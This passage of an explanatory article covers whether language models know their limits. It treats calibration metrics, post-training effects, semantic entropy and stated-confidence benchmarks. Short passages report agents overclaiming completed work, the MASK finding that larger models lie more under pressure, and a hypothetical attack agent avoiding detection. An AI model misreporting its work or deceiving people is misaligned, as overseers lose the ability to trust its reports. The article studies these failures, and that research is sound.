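# Whether language models know the limits of their own knowledge and abilities

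## What would it mean for a model to know its own limits, and how is that measured?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text one piece at a time. They can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks, but they also make mistakes, and a wrong answer often reads as fluently as a right one. A model that knows its own limits can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers test this by asking a model how likely it is to be right, or whether it can do a certain task, and then comparing its reply with how it actually performs.

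The approach comes from psychology, where the ability to monitor one's own thinking is called metacognition. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) reviews measures that compare a person's confidence on each trial with whether that person was right. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveys the same idea as applied to language models and finds no agreed definition of the term there. Most of the tests don't require a definition, or a view on whether the model has anything like an inner life, because they use only the model's confidence and the outcome.

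If a model's confidence tracked its success, people who delegate work to it could focus on checking the parts most likely to be wrong. Self-knowledge also affects how an AI system would act when failure has serious consequences. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) gives the example of an agent instructed to carry out a cyberattack. A failed action can lead to detection, so an agent that can foresee its own failures has more potential for misuse.

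### How a language model produces text

Language models process text as tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a single character. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The study found that". A model might assign 8% to "participants" as the next token, 6% to "women", 5% to "men", 3% to "students", and smaller amounts to thousands of others. The software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next position. This repeats until the model produces a special stop token or reaches a length limit.

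A model usually picks tokens partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the most probable tokens, with higher temperatures spreading the choice more widely. The model can therefore answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next.

The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed the model trillions of tokens of text and adjust its internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting base model does little besides continue text, so if a user types an instruction, the model may add more instructions instead of following it.

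Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on examples of instructions paired with good responses, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main kinds of reinforcement learning. One bases rewards on human preferences between responses, and the other on automatic checks in areas like maths and code, where a computer can verify the result. Pre-training fits the model's token probabilities to the patterns of written text, but both kinds of reinforcement learning shift them towards outputs that earned rewards. This is one reason to suspect that post-training affects how well those probabilities reflect the chance that an answer is right.

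Many current systems are agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a file editor or a command line. Every tool result goes into the agent's context, the accumulated text from which the model continues. The context therefore includes a record of what the agent has done.

### Four things "knowing its limits" can mean

A model could know its limits in the sense of knowing whether a particular answer is right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had models propose answers to questions and then asked them for the probability that a given answer was true, written P(True). They point out that this is a question about the world, since whether George Washington was the first US president does not depend on who proposed that answer.

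Predicting success before an attempt is a different ability. Kadavath and colleagues use P(IK), short for "I know", to mean the probability that a model will answer a question correctly, without reference to any specific answer. Because answers vary between runs, they took the true value to be the fraction of sampled answers that were correct, so a model that gets a trivia question right on 7 runs out of 10 has a true P(IK) of 0.7 for that question. P(IK) is about the particular model, but accurate predictions of it are hard to attribute to self-knowledge, because a model that had learned only which questions are difficult in general could also predict its own failures fairly well. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to agents by predicting whether a whole sequence of file edits, commands and test runs will end in a working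 repair.

A model can also judge its work afterwards. For a one-line answer, this means judging whether the answer is right. After a long task, the model can inspect the finished product and perhaps a record of what it tried. This extra information should help, but a plausible-looking solution can also mislead the model.

The remaining sense is reporting truthfully what was done. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) defines overclaiming as a final response that claims an action or a level of completion contradicted by evidence in the agent's own context, such as claiming to have read a file it never opened. The definition doesn't depend on whether the task succeeded or what the agent intended.

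A model can judge its answers and its chances of success well and still misreport what it did. Suppose an agent has to review 40 files for security flaws. Before starting, it estimates a 60% chance of finding every flaw. After opening 25 files, it is asked again and sensibly lowers the estimate to 40%. Its final message could still state that it reviewed all 40 files. Better estimates of success would not remove this error, because the list of files it opened is already in its context and the message contradicts it.

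Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measure accuracy and honesty separately in *The MASK Benchmark*. They call a model accurate when its belief matches the truth, and honest when its statement matches its belief. They put each model in a situation that gave it an incentive to state something false. To find its belief, they asked about the same fact several times in neutral terms and looked for a consistent answer. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). This is fairly direct evidence that more knowledge does not by itself make a model's statements more truthful, though the models date from early 2025 or before, and pressure to lie is not the same as an ordinary request for a work report.

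### What researchers measure

To measure how well a model judges its answers or its chances of success, a researcher needs a confidence between 0 and 1 for each question or task, and a verdict on whether the model succeeded. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, observe that most benchmarks already supply both. Open-ended writing is harder to assess this way because many different answers are acceptable. Even so, developers rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public documents they examined for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

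The confidence can come from the token probabilities. When a question has lettered options, the probability of the token "B" serves directly as the model's confidence in option B. For a longer answer $y$ to a question $x$, the probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities of its $T$ tokens, $y_1$ to $y_T$, each computed from the text before it:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x) \times p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

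An answer of ten tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability of only about 0.35. To compare answers of different lengths, researchers often take the $T$-th root, where $T$ is the number of tokens, which brings this answer back to 0.9. Free text poses another problem because the model divides its probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington".

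A researcher can instead ask the model to write down a probability, which is its stated confidence ("verbalized" confidence in the literature). Researchers can also observe the model's behaviour, especially abstention, when it declines to answer or replies "I don't know". They can also train a probe, a simple classifier that reads information out of the model's internal activations. These signals are not interchangeable. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse.

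The confidence on question $i$ of $N$ is $p_i$, whatever its source, and the outcome is $y_i$, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so a single answer cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated.

Overconfidence is the average confidence minus the actual success rate, when that difference is positive:

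$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)$$

This shows the direction of the error, but overconfidence on some questions can cancel underconfidence on others.

The expected calibration error, or ECE, avoids the cancelling to some extent. The researcher sorts the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy within each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

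$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is one of $M$ bins and $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in it. The result depends on where the bins begin and end. Some researchers use ten bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of predictions in each bin.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, and lower is better:

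$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule: a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving its true estimate. If the real chance of success is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 minimises the expected penalty, and any higher or lower forecast increases it. Scores from different tests are not directly comparable. A model that guesses at random and always gives the correct odds scores 0.25 on questions with two options and 0.1875 on questions with four. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.1875 as its baseline.

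Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures, whatever the overall level. The usual measure is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve":

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(p_{\text{success}} > p_{\text{failure}})$$

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains the AUROC as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. Ties count as half a win. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Only the order of the confidences matters, so subtracting 0.2 from all of them doesn't change the AUROC.

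### A worked example

Two models each answer ten questions, and each gets five right. Model A gives a confidence of 0.5 every time. Model B gives 0.9 for every right answer and 0.8 for every wrong one.

| | Model A | Model B | Model B, relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence when right | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Confidence when wrong | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Overconfidence | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
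| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.325 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated because it gives every answer 50% confidence and is right half the time. Its Brier score is 0.25, the square of the 0.5 difference between its confidence and each outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Its AUROC is 0.5 because the right and wrong answers in all 25 pairs have the same confidence.

Model B has an average confidence of 0.85 and a success rate of 0.5, so it is overconfident by 0.35. Its answers at 0.9 confidence were all right, a gap of 0.1, and its answers at 0.8 were all wrong, a gap of 0.8. Each group is half the total, so the ECE is 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45. A single bin holding both groups would have given 0.35, so the choice of bins can matter a lot. The Brier score is the average of five penalties of 0.01 and five of 0.64, which is 0.325. The AUROC is 1 because the right answer has the higher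 confidence in all 25 pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

Model A scores better on overconfidence, ECE and Brier score, but a user would want Model B because its confidence scores show which answers to trust. Its answers are right whenever it gives 0.9 and wrong whenever it gives 0.8. A user who notices this can read 0.9 as 1 and 0.8 as 0, which makes Model B perfect on every measure.

The same trick does nothing for Model A. Its ten answers all have the same label, so any new label $c$ must apply to all ten. The Brier score is then

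$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-c)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}c^2 = 0.25 + (c-0.5)^2$$

which is lowest at $c = 0.5$, where Model A already stands. The AUROC stays at 0.5 whatever the label.

The Brier score combines the two kinds of fault, but they can be separated. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) notes that the score splits into a calibration part and a refinement part. Refinement is the uncertainty that remains once every label has its correct value. Model A's 0.25 comes entirely from refinement, while Model B's 0.325 comes entirely from calibration. Two models with similar Brier scores can therefore need different remedies.

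Researchers learn the relabelling from past answers whose outcomes they know, and it works only if new questions resemble the old ones. It can also produce good calibration scores for a model that still cannot tell its successes from its failures. Kaddour and colleagues rescaled the success estimates of a coding agent built on GPT-5.2-Codex and brought its ECE down to 0.01. The AUROC of the original estimates was 0.58, and this kind of rescaling does not change their order, so the agent ended up close to Model A.

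AUROC also has a weakness, because it depends partly on how good the model is at the task. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) argues that task skill limits the information available for judging confidence, so a stronger model may have a higher AUROC without having better self-knowledge. The paper recommends a measure from psychology called meta-d′. In signal detection theory, d′ expresses how well someone separates two kinds of item, such as positive and negative reviews. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings, and dividing it by the real d′ gives the share of the available information that the ratings use. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 all fell short of the ideal ratio of 1 on three such tasks, though every ratio was above 0.5. The method applies to tasks with two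 possible answers, and most studies of language models report AUROC instead.

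## Do a model's token probabilities match how often it is right?

When base models give short answers, their token probabilities match how often they are right fairly well. Post-training often makes the match worse, though rescaling can sometimes fix this. How developers train the models helps explain both findings.

### Why predicting text should produce calibrated probabilities

During pre-training, the model incurs a penalty at every position in the text, called the loss. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

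$$\text{loss} = -\ln p(\text{actual next token})$$

Log loss is 0.11 when a model gives the actual token a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 when it gives a probability of 0.01. Like the Brier score, log loss is a proper scoring rule, so a model minimizes its expected loss by giving the true probabilities.

Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 70% in a set of contexts where "Paris" comes next only 60% of the time. If we lump all other tokens together as one alternative, the average loss is

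$$-(0.6 \ln 0.7 + 0.4 \ln 0.3) \approx 0.696$$

Lowering the probability to 60% reduces the loss to its minimum, 0.673. Training adjusts the model to reduce its loss, so it should remove a gap this regular.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) proved part of this argument in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They considered adjustments of the form "whenever confidence is 70%, lower it to 60%", and showed that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss on test data. They assume, but don't prove, that real training nearly reaches this point, at least for adjustments that are easy for the model to learn. This assumption seems plausible. They contrast language models with image classifiers, some of which are severely overconfident. Developers often keep training a classifier to improve its accuracy after its test loss has begun to rise,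 but they usually stop training a language model before that point.

The argument covers only text that resembles the training data, because training does little to correct errors that rarely come up there. It is also about what people write, which may not be true. If most documents that discuss a question repeat a myth, a well-calibrated model will give the myth a higher probability than the truth. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not separate the truth from what humans say.

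A model with calibrated token probabilities can still be miscalibrated over meanings, because it can express the same answer in many ways. It can also be poor at discrimination, like Model A in the worked example.

### Multiple-choice questions and P(True)

Lettered options avoid the problem of wording because the whole answer is one token. Kadavath and colleagues used them in 2022 to test base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The questions came from BIG Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks; MMLU, which covers 57 subjects; and several smaller sets.

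The largest models were well calibrated on most of this material. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and it also improved when the prompt included five solved examples. Calibration was good even on TruthfulQA, whose questions are built around common misconceptions, though the argument from training gives little reason to expect it there. Accuracy and calibration were not noticeably correlated across the BIG Bench tasks, so the good results did not come only from tasks where the models scored well.

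Calibration depended heavily on the format of the question. It was worse when the model had to write out its chosen answer instead of giving a letter, and much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above". That replacement also sharply reduced accuracy on MMLU, because even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely. Giving it 5 or even 20 solved examples did not correct this.

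This failure makes the good results weaker evidence of self-knowledge. With ordinary options, the model only has to compare the answers with each other. To use "none of the above" properly, it has to judge whether each of the other answers is right on its own, which is closer to what a user needs when the model answers an open question.

P(True) tests that judgement more directly. After the model proposes an answer, researchers use a second prompt to ask it whether that answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the token for "true". Kadavath and colleagues tried this on trivia, arithmetic, maths word problems, missing words in stories, and short computer programs.

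Without solved examples, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated, but it still separated right answers from wrong ones well. Adding 20 examples mainly improved calibration and had less effect on AUROC. The models therefore resembled Model B in the worked example, in that the order of their confidences was informative but the level was off.

Models were worse at judging their own answers than at judging options written by people, probably because a model's mistakes tend to look plausible to it. Showing the model five of its own attempts at the question before asking about one of them helped, though less for long solutions and code. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right substantially more often than the model's answers overall, and this gap grew with model size.

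*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) also found that the more capable model's probabilities matched its accuracy more closely, using practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen option a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability. The two models differ in more than size, so this is weaker evidence about scale than results from a series of models trained in the same way.

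### What post-training does to the probabilities

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the model's calibration before and after post-training. On a subset of MMLU, post-training raised the ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.007 to 0.074, or from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points. A loss of ability is unlikely to be the reason, since the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI gave them.

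Both figures may look better than they would under another common method. OpenAI's chart uses the probabilities of all four options, including those the model considered unlikely. Kadavath and colleagues counted only the top option when calculating ECE, which they note gives a larger error.

The training argument no longer applies once developers use reinforcement learning, because the rewards do not penalise a mismatch between probability and frequency. Kadavath and colleagues saw similar damage in an assistant that they had trained on human preferences. They largely repaired it by raising the temperature, which changes each option's probability $p_i$ to

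$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Kadavath and colleagues used a temperature of $T = 2.5$, which turns a 97% to 3% split between two options into about 80% to 20%. The same setting worked on three sets of questions, which suggests that post-training had mostly made the probabilities too extreme. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that a temperature change couldn't undo.

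Results from newer models partly support that warning. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) repeated the multiple-choice test on base, post-trained and reasoning models from several developers. In most families, models tuned to follow instructions put nearly all their probability on one option, whether or not it was right. Mistral's models were the main exception. P(True) also failed, as many models gave almost every answer a score close to 1.

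Müller and colleagues conclude that these scores no longer separate right answers from wrong ones and that rescaling cannot fix this. That may go too far, because they relied on calibration charts and did not use AUROC as a criterion. Probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.99 fall in the same bin on a chart, but the answers given the higher probability could still be right more often. With two options, a temperature of 2.5 would spread these probabilities out to about 0.98 and 0.86. If their order is random, no temperature will help. A test of discrimination, such as AUROC, is needed to tell the two cases apart.

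Calibration varied among reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral settled on an option early in their working, and their probabilities became concentrated on it. Qwen3 and models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 compared several options, and their calibration was about as good as that of base models, or better. Results varied more by developer than by model size, but the developers have not published enough about their training to show why.

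Another possible fix is to take the confidence estimate from the base model. *BaseCal* (2026) did this for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model at three stages of post-training and outperformed the competing methods at each stage. The approach worked badly in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), which used base models to score the answers of five Qwen3 reasoning models. Checking how often sampled answers agreed was more reliable. This is probably because a reasoning model's long working is unlike the text its base model was trained on, so the base model's probabilities no longer indicate whether the answer is right.

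### Grouping answers by meaning

On open-ended questions, a model's token probabilities can make it look unsure of its answer when it is only unsure how to phrase it.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, dealt with this by measuring uncertainty over meanings. Their measure, semantic entropy, builds on ordinary entropy, which is low when one outcome has most of the probability and high when many outcomes share it. If $p(c)$ is the total probability of all answers with meaning $c$, then

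$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_c p(c) \ln p(c)$$

They illustrate it with two sets of answers to the question "What is the capital of France?":

| | Paris, Rome, London | Paris, It's Paris, London |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each wording | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 |
| Entropy over wordings | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Probability of each meaning | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| Entropy over meanings | 0.94 | 0.33 |

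Ordinary entropy is the same in both cases. Semantic entropy falls to 0.33 in the second because "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer with a probability of 0.9.

A researcher samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same, and computes the entropy from the groups. Kuhn and colleagues grouped answers with a smaller language model, which put two together if each implied the other in the context of the question. They checked 300 of its decisions by hand and found it was right about 93% of the time on one set of questions and 96% on another. Fewer than 20 samples per question were often enough. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) replaces the implication test with distances between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

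On trivia questions, semantic entropy was better than ordinary entropy or P(True) at predicting which answers were right, and its advantage grew with model size. This is evidence that it can discriminate between right and wrong answers. Calibration needs a different measure, because an entropy of 0.33 doesn't mean a 33% chance that an answer is right or wrong.

Grouping answers by meaning cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time. If every sample gives the same wrong city, the semantic entropy is zero. Entropy can also be high when the answers are correct. Kadavath and colleagues found that ordinary entropy became a less reliable sign of correctness on programming problems as models grew, because larger models often wrote several different programs that all worked.

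### Are models calibrated over meanings?

A researcher can group a model's sampled answers by meaning and use the largest group's share of the samples as the model's confidence. If 35 of 50 samples mean "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. The model is calibrated over meanings if the largest group is right on 70% of the questions where it has a 70% share, and likewise for other shares.

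Nakkiran and colleagues used this measure in more than 650 experiments, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They sampled 50 responses to each question, on two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word, a phrase or a sentence, even those with under a billion parameters. Calibration did not improve with accuracy. So this measure does not show the size trend that Kadavath and colleagues saw on multiple-choice questions.

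The earlier argument about loss can be extended to explain how training on tokens produces this result. If the largest group has a 70% share but is right only 60% of the time, the model could reduce its loss by making every wording in that group less probable. To do so, it has to adjust its probabilities from the first token onwards, which requires some internal estimate of which answer it is going to give. Making that estimate should be feasible for the capital of France but much harder for a maths problem with many steps.

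The experiments fit this account. Base models were calibrated on maths when they answered immediately but underconfident when they wrote out their working first. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, even though many samples disagreed with it. Nakkiran and colleagues also trained small add-ons to predict Qwen2.5 base models' answers to these problems. When an add-on predicted the answers well, the underlying model tended to be well calibrated.

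Many post-trained models were miscalibrated over meanings, and most of those were overconfident. In one comparison of three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the base version and a version trained to imitate good responses were better calibrated than a version further trained to favour preferred responses over rejected ones. The argument predicts this, because imitation training uses the same loss as pre-training and preference training does not.

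Müller and colleagues found a more favourable result for post-trained models. They sampled ten responses per prompt from 12 post-trained and reasoning models, collecting 685,000 long responses, mostly to science and maths questions. Agreement between samples was well calibrated across model families, but P(True) and stated confidence were not.

The two studies measured slightly different things. For multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues had the model judge each option separately and measured how often its judgements agreed, while Nakkiran and colleagues grouped answers to open questions. Müller and colleagues also summarised their charts by the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which can be high even if the model is always overconfident. Both sets of results are consistent with agreement being a useful guide to which answers are right. Whether 70% agreement means a 70%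 chance of being right seems to depend on the model and task, so a user would need to check it on questions with known answers.

Both studies used open-weight models, whose developers release the internal numbers so that anyone can run the model and read its probabilities. Many commercial models return only text, so outsiders cannot test their token probabilities. Outsiders can still sample several answers and count how many agree, but ten samples cost roughly ten times as much as one, and it is cheaper to ask the model how confident it is.

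## Does the confidence a model states match how often it is right?

Asking a model for its confidence works with any chatbot and takes only a few extra tokens. The stated confidence is usually too high, but in the better models it still helps separate right answers from wrong ones.

### How researchers ask

Most prompts ask for an answer and a probability, either from 0 to 1 or as a percentage. Some researchers instead use a scale of verbal labels such as "almost certain" (*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, 2026). Others ask for several guesses with a probability for each. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) had models give a probability for every option of a multiple-choice question, and rescaled the numbers when they didn't add up to 1.

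None of these methods reads the token probabilities. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.4, and the software picks "Canberra". The model then generates its stated confidence the same way it generates any other text. Nothing copies the 0.6 into the reply, so the model may well write "95%".

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns from text how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right. This is a good reason to distrust the number a base model gives for its confidence. The argument is weaker for post-trained models, because post-training could in principle make that number match the model's accuracy.

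Lin, Hilton and Evans showed in 2022 that a model can learn to state confidence that matches how often it is right. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), they trained GPT-3 to write probabilities such as "61%" for its own answers. *Safeguarding large language models*, another survey, notes that GPT-3 did this without using its token probabilities.

In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that the confidence stated by models trained on human feedback was often better calibrated than the models' token probabilities. This is consistent with post-training making token probabilities less well calibrated. Xiong and colleagues soon reported that stated confidence was still too high, and that no prompting method fixed this for every model and set of questions.

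### Is it better than the token probabilities?

Later comparisons disagree about whether stated confidence or token probability is the better signal. Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure token probability, since the probability of an answer depends on the text before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) collected answers and stated confidence from five open-weight chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. They then measured the token probability of the same answers after different prompts.

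The answer's average token probability was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The difference is probably large because a chat model normally responds to a bare question with a full sentence, which makes a one-word answer unlikely.

The prompt also affected how well the token probabilities separated right from wrong answers. Their AUROC rose from 0.57 after the bare question to 0.76 after the original prompt. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70, so it looks better than the token probabilities in the first case and worse in the second. Which of the two measures was better clearly changed in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. When a model judges its own answers, Kim and Kang recommend using the prompt that produced them, which favours the token probabilities here.

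### A few favourite numbers

Models tend to use only a small part of the confidence scale. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* tested several older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, on 2,487 questions in the style of US medical exams. Their typical stated confidence was between 90 and 100, in multiples of five, and it stayed above 80 whether the answer was right or wrong.

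Small models can be worse. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found that Gemma 3 4B stated close to the maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions but got only 57% right. The AUROC was 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, so the stated confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) looked for the same pattern in six larger models, using questions on general knowledge, grade-school maths and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common confidence scores made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often and was right on 85% of the questions where it did so.

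The models used only a few confidence values, but these still separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.88 across the six models. Relabelling could change GPT-5.2's 95 to 85, but it would help less with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave the same confidence to more than two thirds of its answers.

### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant and colleagues designed ConfidenceBench to test stated confidence in 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It has 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each, which the first author wrote by hand and kept private so that they could not enter training data. There are 50 questions of each of these types:

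- Spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over onto a table.
- Calculations with several steps, where one slip gives a plausible wrong answer.
- Word lookup, such as the fifth word of a certain chapter of a Harry Potter book.
- Unknowable facts, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

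The models were asked for a letter and a probability from 0 to 100, and told that 25 means a random guess. Each model answered every question three times. The main measure is the Brier score, where lower is better.

The researchers compare each score with a "calibrated-random" baseline. This is what a model would get if it picked an option at random every time and always stated 25%. It would be right a quarter of the time, with a penalty of 0.75² for each right answer and 0.25² for each wrong one:

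$$0.25 \times 0.75^2 + 0.75 \times 0.25^2 = 0.1875$$

A model that scores higher than this answers correctly more often than the random guesser, but its stated confidence is so inaccurate that it loses the advantage.

Accuracy alone can improve a Brier score, and the baseline doesn't adjust for this because it is the same for every model. The last column of the table helps to account for it by giving $a(1-a)$, the score a model with accuracy $a$ would get if it stated $a$ as its confidence on every question, as Model A does in the worked example.

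| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Score if it always stated its average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5 High | 75.8% | 0.121 | 0.076 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.201 |
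| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.083 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Low | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.078 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.096 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.141 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.110 | 0.207 |
| *Calibrated-random baseline* | *25%* | *0.1875* | *0* | *0.1875* |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.124 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 | 0.212 |
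| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.188 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.169 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 | 0.247 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 69% of questions, but its Brier score was no better than if it had stated 69% every time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse. It nearly always stated a confidence either close to 25% or above 80%, and its high-confidence answers were often wrong.

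ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. By Brier score this rests on very little, because Claude Opus 4.6 led only before rounding and both scores varied more than that between runs. The last column gives the claim better support. Claude Opus 4.6 improved on its constant-confidence score by 0.079 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview by 0.040, so more of the Gemini model's good score came from being right often. Models with almost equal accuracy could also differ widely, as GPT-5 Nano (0.133) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.213) did.

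These results depend on the mix of questions and the scoring of refusals. Most models did well on the maths questions and were well calibrated on them. On the unknowable questions, they usually stated 25% confidence but were right much more often, which suggests that the answer options contained clues. The OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 models declined many of the word-lookup questions, mostly on copyright grounds, and GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of all questions. The researchers scored each refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence, which carries a far smaller penalty than a confident mistake. The Claude models almost never refused, so they gained little from this rule.

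The human result comes from one volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question. It shows that a person can do about as well as the best of these models on this test, but it is weak evidence of how well people in general would do.

### Hard questions and easy questions

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2025 and earlier on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but their accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on difficult logic questions from the US law school admission test, but almost all were underconfident on easier questions about science and reading passages.

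Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect, and people show it too. It appears whenever confidence changes too little with difficulty. If a model states about 85% confidence on every question, it will be overconfident on sets of questions where it gets 60% right and underconfident on those where it gets 95% right.

Michael and colleagues built a test, LifeEval, to vary the difficulty while keeping the type of question the same. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the real probability. For guesses within one year, models stated a probability of 34% on average, while the real figure was 10%.

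On LifeEval, the five reasoning models stated their confidence much more accurately than the six chat models. The reasoning models' average confidence was 53.5%, and their answers had a 54.2% chance of being right on average. For the chat models, the figures were 66.5% and 52.8%. Claude Haiku 3, the most overconfident model, barely changed its confidence as the questions became harder. LifeEval suits reasoning models because a model can work out the probability from what it knows about lifespans. A model has no comparable information about its own mistakes, and the reasoning models were still overconfident on the logic questions.

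### People and models rating themselves

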